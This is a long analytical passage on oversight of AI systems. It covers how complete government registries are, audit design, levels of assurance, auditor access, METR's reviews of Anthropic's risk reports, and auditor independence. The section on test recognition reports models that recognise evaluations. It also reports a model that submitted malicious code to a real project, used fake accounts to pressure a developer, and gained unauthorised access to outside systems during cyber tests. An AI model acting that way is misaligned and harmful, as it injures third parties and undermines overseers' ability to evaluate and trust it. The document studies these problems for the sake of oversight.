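American agencies must list their uses of AI under a 2023 defence spending law and rules from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The latest inventory contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up 105 per cent from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the rise at 69 per cent. The two use different starting totals, as a 69 per cent rise fits the 2024 total of 2,133 in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. Perhaps one total was compiled before some agencies had reported.

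The US federal inventory's total of 3,611 AI uses includes many that are not in use and omits some that are. Only 1,818 had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), so roughly half the list is not in use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report common commercial products in bulk, because listing every instance would be impracticable, and exempts the Defense Department. The Justice Department lists 315 entries but acknowledges withholding some information because of legal restrictions on sharing it, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, so readers know its inventory has a gap but not how large it is.

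Brookings adds that agencies write their own entries, that some offices are unsure what to report, and that the inventories leave out AI used through DOGE, the second Trump administration's cost-cutting programme. Some agencies give their uses no lasting identifier, and the combined lists for 2023 and 2024 dropped the identifiers that did exist. When an entry disappears between years, a researcher can't tell whether the agency stopped using the tool or renamed it.

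In 2023 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared these inventories at 23 civilian agencies with the federal requirements. Most had faults despite the legal duty, and GAO recommended that 15 agencies add missing information and bring their data into line. GAO worked mainly from what agencies had reported, so it could also have missed tools that they never mentioned.

### A list made by outsiders

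Researchers can also compile a list themselves, so a company cannot stay off it by failing to register. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 AI agents and describes each one's legal position, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluations and safety. It can include commercial products that government registers leave out.

The index deliberately covers only the most widely used agents, on the assumption that these have the greatest effect, and describes a few in detail rather than many briefly. This is a serious problem for estimating what a registry misses, because an obscure agent, such as one that screens tenants for a few hundred landlords, would be unlikely to appear. The compilers also changed the criteria for inclusion substantially after the first edition in 2024, so comparing the two editions would not show how fast the field is growing.

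### Estimating what is missing from two lists

The method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake also works with two lists of AI systems. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates how much of the population they caught the first time.

Suppose that a government register contains 400 systems, that researchers independently compile a list of 300, and that 100 systems are on both. The researchers found 100 of the register's 400, or one in four. If they also found one in four of all the systems that exist, their 300 systems are a quarter of the total, which must be about 1,200. In general,

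estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ number on both = (400 × 300) ÷ 100 = 1,200.

Together the lists contain 400 + 300 − 100 = 600 different systems. About 600 more, half of the estimated total of 1,200, are on neither list. Allowing for chance alone, the usual 95 per cent range for the total would be roughly 1,030 to 1,360.

That range looks reassuringly narrow, but it takes for granted that a system's presence on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other. Real lists rarely satisfy this. Officials and researchers read the same news and hear about the same products. Suppose that there are really 2,600 systems, 200 of them well known:

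| | Exist | On the register | On the researchers' list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known systems | 200 | 160 | 100 | 80 |
| Obscure systems | 2,400 | 240 | 200 | 20 |
| All systems | 2,600 | 400 | 300 | 100 |

The bottom row has the same 400, 300 and 100 as before, so the formula again gives 1,200. The true total is 2,600, because 2,000 systems are on neither list, not the 600 that the formula implies. The famous systems inflate the overlap, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. A larger sample would not help, because the error comes from how the compilers found the systems.

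Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct counts, (160 × 100) ÷ 80 = 200 for the well-known systems and (240 × 200) ÷ 20 = 2,400 for the obscure ones. But this works only if the researchers know what makes a system visible and can sort the lists by it. Even then, the method cannot count systems that have no chance of appearing on either list, such as a tool that an employer built for itself and never mentioned.

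The estimate can also be too high. If the same product has different names on the two lists and the researchers miss 20 of the 100 matches, the formula gives 1,500. The missing identifiers in the American inventories would cause such missed matches. If the lists differ in scope, the formula may not work at all. The British records and the AI Agent Index, for example, might have no system in common, and the formula would then divide by zero.

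A good second list would therefore have the same scope as the register and come from a source unrelated to publicity, such as invoices. Better yet, an inspector could choose 50 Dutch municipalities at random, go through their software and count how many of the algorithms are in the register. If 60 out of 200 were registered, coverage would be about 30 per cent, an estimate that doesn't assume two lists are independent. This would cost more than comparing spreadsheets, and the inspector would still need the right to examine the software.

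### What goes with a fuller registry

The best evidence that a duty to register makes a difference comes from Britain, where the number of records rose from six to 59 in about a year. Departments' use of algorithms can't plausibly have grown tenfold in that time, so the new requirement, or officials' work in applying it, very likely caused most of the increase. The figures don't show which mattered more, so the rule might have achieved much less without follow-up, and a determined team might have achieved nearly as much without the rule.

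The Dutch register has about ten times as many entries as the British one, although the Netherlands has no general legal duty to register systems and only about a quarter of the UK's population. Scope probably explains much of the difference, since many Dutch entries come from municipalities and describe fairly simple tools, while the British duty covers only central departments. The totals therefore don't show which register is more complete, or that voluntary registers are fuller than mandatory ones.

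The American inventories have the best-documented faults, partly because GAO looked for them. No comparable review of the Chinese filings has come to light, so they may seem to have fewer faults only because nobody independent has checked. The requirement to display a filing number ought to make evasion riskier, but without a count of unfiled services, that remains a reasonable guess.

Government registers are less complete where the responsible ministry lacks authority, as with the Dutch autonomous bodies and the public bodies attached to British departments, and where police or defence information is secret. It is less clear what would close these gaps. A global registry would face the same lack of authority at every national border.

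The British government intends to extend its requirement to the wider public sector over time. It could get better evidence of the requirement's effect by applying it to public bodies at different dates, in random order, and having inspectors search a sample of them for tools before and after. The change in the share of tools on record would show the effect.

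## What an auditor examines and what access is needed

The invented registry record lists the CV-screening service as having "passed name and age tests". An employer reading this cannot tell how many CVs the auditor tried, who chose them, or how large a gap in scores would have counted as a failure. The answers depend on choices the auditor and the vendor make at the start, and on how much the vendor lets the auditor see.

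### One audit from start to finish

In the example, the vendor switched to a new version of the language model on 14 September, after its June audit. Suppose it now hires an auditor to examine the service again.

They first agree on the scope, meaning the product, version and risks that the auditor will examine. Here that means age discrimination in the service as employers have used it since 14 September. A vendor could get a misleadingly good result by leaving out an awkward part, such as a special version built for its largest customer. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors adjust the scope when problems emerge.

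The auditor then needs a criterion precise enough for a system to fail it. For example, the criterion could be that when two CVs differ only in the applicant's age, the older applicant's chance of reaching the interview list is at most 2 percentage points lower. A requirement that the system "treats older applicants fairly" would be too vague.

No settled criteria of this kind exist for the gravest risks from advanced models. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra has worked on investigations by METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates the most capable models, and thinks outsiders should concentrate for now on producing evidence, as scientists do. Brundage and colleagues also say that audits need meaningful standards, so the disagreement is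 mostly about what should come first. Cotra's objection applies less to narrower claims, such as a company's statement that it followed its own release procedure.

The auditor then needs an employer's account to run the age test, and the vendor's instructions, logs and history of changes to find the cause of any gap. The auditor must confirm that the test account runs the same version as the live service, for example by sending the same CVs through both. The vendor should not see the test CVs, because it could tune the service to them. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

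Suppose the auditor submits 1,000 pairs of CVs, identical except for age, and gets these results:

| | Older applicant makes the list | Older applicant does not |
|---|---|---|
| Younger applicant makes the list | 155 pairs | 59 pairs |
| Younger applicant does not | 16 pairs | 770 pairs |

The younger applicant makes the list in 214 of the 1,000 pairs and the older one in 171, a gap of 4.3 percentage points. Chance could account for some of this. Only the younger applicant makes the list in 59 pairs, and only the older one in 16, so the standard error is √(59 + 16 − 43²/1,000) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.86 points. The usual 95 per cent range is therefore 4.3 ± 1.7, or 2.6 to 6.0 points. The service fails because this whole range is above the limit of 2 points.

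With only 100 pairs in the same proportions, the range would have been about −1 to 10 points, and the auditor could not have concluded anything. A vendor that wants to advertise "no evidence of age bias" therefore has a reason to pay for a small test.

The finding should separate what the auditor observed, which is the gap, from its likely cause. If the logs show that the gap appeared on 14 September, the new model version is the likely cause, but the vendor might have changed its instructions on the same day.

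The vendor then receives a draft and can reply. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The vendor might show that in 30 pairs the older applicant also had a different job title, and the auditor would have to redo those pairs. The vendor might also fix the fault, perhaps by removing graduation years before the model reads the CVs. If a second test finds a gap of 0.6 points, with a range from −0.4 to 1.6, the service passes.

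The report should still include the first result, because the faulty version ranked applicants for weeks. METR (2026) did something similar when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. It published both its original review, based on the report as first received, and an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and it recommended the original review to readers.

The audit ends with an opinion. In this case, the auditor could state that the corrected service met the age criterion on the date of the second test, using the named versions of the model and the instructions. The opinion should add that the auditor did not examine disability or what recruiters do with the list. Brundage and colleagues want each opinion to state its assumptions and to expire when an important one no longer holds.

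### The model, the system and the organisation

The age test examined a system in the setting where it was used. It did not cover the underlying model or the vendor's safety practices, such as who approved the September change and whether anyone tested it first.

Confusing these objects leads to what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the overall risk. An auditor might examine a company's best-known product and miss an internal tool with wider permissions. The tested version might differ from the one in use because someone has since relaxed a filter. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm inside a program that chains many steps. A company may also protect its public service well but store the model's parameters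 carelessly, in which case a thief who copied them could run the model without the safeguards.

According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safeguard, a classifier that screens what people ask a model or what it answers. The gap affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks. An auditor who tested only the model, or read only the description of the safeguard, could easily have missed it.

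Brundage and colleagues conclude that the whole company is the best object for an audit. This is persuasive for developers that use their most capable systems only internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined the AI agents that these companies use internally, which tests of released products would not cover. The conclusion is less persuasive for the screening service, because a vendor with excellent procedures can still sell a biased ranking, and a rejected applicant needs to know about the ranking. Auditors who examine a whole organisation may also be tempted to check that a form exists without testing whether the safeguard works.

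### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report "no serious problems found" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can conclude | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | a few weeks to a few months | queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some documents; key staff | one system has no glaring faults | abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
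| AAL-2, moderate | at least several months | parts of the model's inner workings; samples of logs and training data; incident records; staff in several departments | the company ran its tests as described and followed its rules in the areas examined | faults in areas not sampled; secret training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | several years | all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | there were no undisclosed large training runs | tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised chips |
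| AAL-4, very high | continuous | several independent teams; unannounced inspections; tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware | the company complies even if it has been trying to cheat | entirely new methods of evasion |

The largest step is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so these audits can catch carelessness but would probably miss a well-planned fraud. AAL-4 borrows from arms control treaty verification and would rely partly on cryptographic checks. It would suit an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China.

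In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

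A public registry that displayed these levels would have to explain that they measure the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety. An AAL-3 audit could find with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Many small vendors also could not afford even an AAL-1 audit at these prices. The levels were designed for the leading developers, and the vendor's age test needs far less time and access.

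### What each kind of access allows

With query-only access, often called black-box access, an auditor sends requests to a model and reads the answers. A single example proves that the model can do something, but finding no examples is much weaker evidence that it cannot or will not do it.

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent. The auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model answers fewer than about three in 1,000 such requests. If users sent a million of them a year, that rate would still allow up to about 3,000 dangerous answers. The calculation holds only if the auditor's requests resemble real ones, but a determined attacker will look for requests the auditor did not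 think of.

METR reached the limits of this method in June 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model tested by METR had completed. The tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR wrote that it would need more hard ones. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends in earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

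The evaluation of the next version, Mythos 5.1, relied more on Anthropic. METR (2026) could query the model and read its reasoning for ten business days, but based its assessment primarily on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. This resembles AAL-1 and is best read as a check of whether the company's account is plausible.

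An auditor with *grey-box* access sees some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. *White-box* access covers everything, including the parameters and training data. Auditors with deeper access can switch off safeguards to see the worst case, train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and look for signs that it is deliberately doing badly on a test. They can also confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. However, they can't tell from a model's parameters whether a manager overruled the safety team.

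An auditor needs access to documents and staff. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how much can depend on such records. Anthropic argued that models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe, and cited a survey of how its model was used. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

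Preparing evidence for an outsider can itself reveal problems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, and found three in which a model gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and that staff noticed the omission only while assembling material for METR. A scan of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. Anthropic might have discovered the omission anyway, but the outside request gave its staff a reason to recheck the files.

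### Protecting what auditors see

Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, because an auditor who can copy a model's parameters could leak them or be hacked. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to match security measures to the type of access. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published their framework, which draws on three workshops and on discussions with 39 experts from AI companies, testing organisations and elsewhere. Google supported the project.

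The framework sets six types of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure, against seven security risks:

- someone steals the model;
- someone reconstructs its abilities, for example by collecting large numbers of answers;
- someone tampers with the model;
- someone learns how to get round its safeguards;
- the auditor exposes confidential material by accident;
- an attacker steals the auditor's login details;
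- access continues after the audit has ended.

The framework gives each combination a provisional severity rating and assigns technical, procedural or contractual controls to the developer, the auditor or both. Its principles are to give auditors only the access they need, for only as long as they need it, and to assume that a breach will happen at some point. An auditor who only sends queries could be given a limited number of queries and a login that expires. One who examines the parameters could be required to work on the developer's premises, on a computer from which nothing can be copied.

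Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements, such as dividing sensitive material among auditors so that no one person sees it all. They also want to prevent developers from watching the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a protected computing environment that shields both sides' secrets, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

Because the framework lists the risks of giving auditors access, developers could use it to justify refusing. It could equally help auditors, because a developer that refused a request would have to name the risk and explain why the listed controls were not enough. Hurel and colleagues did not consider access for government regulators or cover open-weight models, which leaves two gaps for a global regime.

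### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review shows how much an outside expert can assess from documents alone. It covered the part of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its rating on a chain of eight claims. These include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. A reviewer can examine each claim and ask whether the rating would still hold if that claim were wrong.

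Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

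METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

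METR's agreement with Anthropic was based on limited capability, so it will stop holding as models improve. Agreement based on working safeguards might have lasted longer. The limits of capability are also hard to establish, as METR found when it tested Mythos 5 in June, although those tests measured skill at software and research, not the ability to act covertly. METR also could not tell from the report alone whether Anthropic had left out something important.

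A second METR team had much deeper access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different parts of the risk report, so they do not show that deeper access caused the sharper finding. However, METR could hardly have tested the threshold so closely without internal data.

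The deeper access made the conclusions harder for readers to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. This November assessment drew on much richer evidence than the October review, but readers have to trust METR about that evidence. They can see nearly all of METR's reasoning in the October review, which relied on rather thin evidence.

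In October Anthropic promised a METR team "employee-like access" as part of closer cooperation (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions. Before the announcement, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to the company, too small and too easily dismissed to be a real check.

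### When a model recognises a test

Even with deep access, an auditor cannot be sure that a model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. The model may detect that it is probably being tested, which is called test recognition or evaluation awareness. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

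This figure does not mean that the model was hiding bad behaviour in 96 per cent of the tests. A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested, dismiss it and carry on as usual, or it can behave well whether or not anyone is watching. But from good behaviour in such a test alone, an auditor cannot tell whether a model is well behaved or behaves well only when it suspects a test.

An audit's conclusions can be much weaker if the model behaves differently when it identifies a prompt as a likely test. Suppose that an auditor runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. If the model behaves as it would in ordinary use, the auditor can conclude that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3 per cent, as in the earlier calculation. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it identifies a likely test. If it does so in 96 per cent of the tests, only the other 40 are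 informative, and the upper limit rises to about 7 per cent. Running more tests of the same kind lowers this limit only slowly, because 24 out of every 25 are uninformative.

A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is, if it does something harmful because it believes nothing around it is real. This possibility came up after a test by the AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had access to the real internet. The model acted outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the developer.

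The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), this did not lower the rate of attacks, which is evidence against the idea that the model attacked because it thought the target was simulated. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement. The attack rates alone can't show which explanation is right, because either cause would lower them.

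Auditors can respond by changing one clue at a time, as in the replay, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. They can build tests from real tasks so that fewer details look artificial. They can also read the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, although it may recognise a test without saying so there. Access to the model's inner workings might reveal some of these cases. In their opinion, auditors should then report how often the model appeared to recognise the tests, and express less confidence where that share is high. Anthropic's risk report lists as one of its limitations that test recognition may be more common than the company believes.

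Records of ordinary use are better evidence than tests the model can recognise, which is one reason to keep checking a system after release. An auditor of a CV-screening service could mix test CVs with real applications over several weeks, so that the model has little basis for telling them apart. A test of whether a model would sabotage its developer's work is much harder to disguise, because convincing opportunities for sabotage rarely come up in ordinary tasks.

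## Who accredits, pays and supervises the auditors

Even an auditor with good tests and full access may have a reason to report less than the tests show. The vendor of the CV-screening service chose its auditor, pays the fee and will decide next year whether to rehire it. An auditor who reports a 4.3-point gap between younger and older applicants may lose the client to a competitor who would have tested 100 pairs of CVs and found nothing conclusive. An auditor can under-report without taking a bribe, simply by leaving an awkward question out of the scope or giving the client the benefit of the doubt.

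Research on credit ratings suggests that ratings depend partly on who pays for them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

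### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from a two-year field experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit by a firm they hire and pay.

The rules already contained safeguards that would sound reassuring in a proposal for AI, but they did little good. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and gave them only a cursory review.

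The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of them, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
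- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, Duflo and colleagues found that 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 6 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors.

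Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system about six months after the last audit visits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. About 30 per cent of eligible plants submitted no audit in a typical year, and the new system did not change that share by a statistically significant amount.

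### What carries over to AI

AI auditors face the same conflict of interest, so the finding that the same firm reports differently depending on who appoints and pays it should apply to them too. Random re-checks also suit AI systems that outsiders can query. A second auditor could test the screening service with a fresh set of CVs in an afternoon, without a site visit. But the vendor may have changed its model overnight, whereas a factory changes little in ten days, so the vendor would have to keep the audited version available for re-checks. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that auditors may also need the model's parameters for some tests.

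Re-checks are much less useful for the most serious AI risks. Gujarat's auditors and re-checkers measured the same pollutants in the same way, so a large difference was good evidence of a false report. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models to game the existing benchmarks. If two honest auditors can reach opposite conclusions about this risk, a disagreement does not show that either was dishonest.

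Suppose a lenient report keeps a client who brings the auditor $50,000 in profit. If re-checks cover one audit in five and always expose a false report, leniency becomes unprofitable on average once the penalty for being caught exceeds $50,000 ÷ 0.2, or $250,000. If a re-check exposes only half of the false reports, the penalty must exceed $500,000. Auditors must therefore stand to lose more when a claim is harder to measure, because a re-check is less likely to expose a false report. A small firm with few other clients may not have that much to lose.

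### The White House accord

The most prominent recent commitment to outside audits of AI companies leaves the conflict of interest unresolved. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

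1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

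The fourth layer improves on an arrangement in which auditors report only to the managers whose work they review. But directors answer to the company's owners, who may prefer a quiet settlement to a published finding.

The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards, and the text mentions that laws might follow.

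Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord never defines who may carry out the external assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company that hired a firm that had helped to design its controls, agreed on a narrow scope and received a favourable report would keep the same promise as one that submitted to a thorough examination by auditors with no ties to it. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the objection is sound, because almost any assessment could satisfy the third layer.

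### Anthropic's terms for its evaluators

Anthropic's arrangements show how hard independence is to achieve, even for a company that wants it. In September it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded" evaluator, one that works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

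Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it says the money should come from pooled or government funds, which do not exist yet. Accenture, the evaluator, is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. A large consulting firm can probably survive losing one client more easily than a small auditor can. But Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI, and a damning report on a product it relies on could be awkward for that work.

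In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes closer to meeting this condition. The nonprofit raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its August 2026 funding update, and took no payment for its eleven weeks at Anthropic. It still needs Anthropic's permission to see anything confidential, which could tempt an evaluator to soften its criticism in order to be invited back. METR's October review shows little sign of this, as METR called part of Anthropic's risk report far from adequate.

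A week after Anthropic's October announcement, the human rights lawyer Evelyn Aswad asked whether the company's approach would create meaningful oversight (*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Just Security, 2026). One reason for doubt is that Anthropic can require redactions. These must fall within agreed categories, but EconoTimes reports that Anthropic decides whether a passage belongs in one of them. A neutral referee for disputed redactions would remove much of this worry at little cost.

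Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners are more independent and have stronger rights of access, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss them and must by law show them its records. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The proposal could bring the arrangement closer to bank examination if it gives a government the power to appoint the evaluators.

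### Registering and licensing auditors

The main remedies address different weaknesses, so a regime would probably need several of them.

| Remedy | What it can prevent | What it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration or licensing | unknown or unqualified people selling audits | a company can pick the most lenient auditor on the list | California has enacted a register; Virginia is studying licences |
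| Accreditation | certifiers without the right skills or procedures | the client still chooses and pays | an international standard exists for one kind of AI audit |
| Pooled fees and assignment | shopping for a lenient auditor | careless work by auditors with little to lose | proposed for AI |
| Random re-checks | false reports | claims that nobody can measure reliably | tested on pollution audits |
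| Standards board | narrow or outdated tests | companies that ignore the board, unless a law backs it | proposed for AI; US financial auditing has one |
| Liability | careless opinions | harm too large for any auditor to pay for | varies by country |

American states have started with registration and licensing. Registration records who is in the business, while licensing also requires auditors to pass some test of competence. States enacted three relevant laws in 2026, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and testified for the California bills.

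California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids anyone outside it to offer or conduct an AI audit. Its companion, SB 813, calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will develop standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the state's term for outside auditors. Virginia does not license AI auditors yet. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law, and the earliest licensing bill would come in 2027. Illinois began with an audit duty for frontier developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on independent verification.

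Under California's ban, an auditor who loses registration also loses the right to work there, and the threat of that loss makes re-checks effective. But until the working groups finish the standards, registration may lend respectability to anyone who fills in the form. A ban on unregistered audits also needs a careful definition of "audit", because a loose one could include tests that journalists and academics run uninvited, as ProPublica did with the COMPAS program. Those audits are the least exposed to pressure from a client.

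### Accrediting the certifiers

In accreditation, a body that does not sell audits checks the auditor. Within AI, accreditation is most developed for management systems, which are a company's policies and procedures for handling AI. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets out what such a system should contain. Certification bodies inspect companies against it and issue certificates. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies, including the competence of their auditors. A national accreditation body assesses each certification body against those requirements.

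In the example, the vendor might hire a certification body to inspect its procedures, and the vendor's customers could check whether the national accreditation body recognises the certifier. The rules that ISO/IEC 42006 builds on also prohibit a certifier from approving a management system it recently helped the client design, which would rule out the worst case Desai describes.

A certificate would not show whether the service treats older applicants fairly, because it covers the vendor's procedures and not the rankings. The client still chooses and pays the certifier, and the example of Gujarat's certified auditors shows that a certificate can achieve little under that arrangement.

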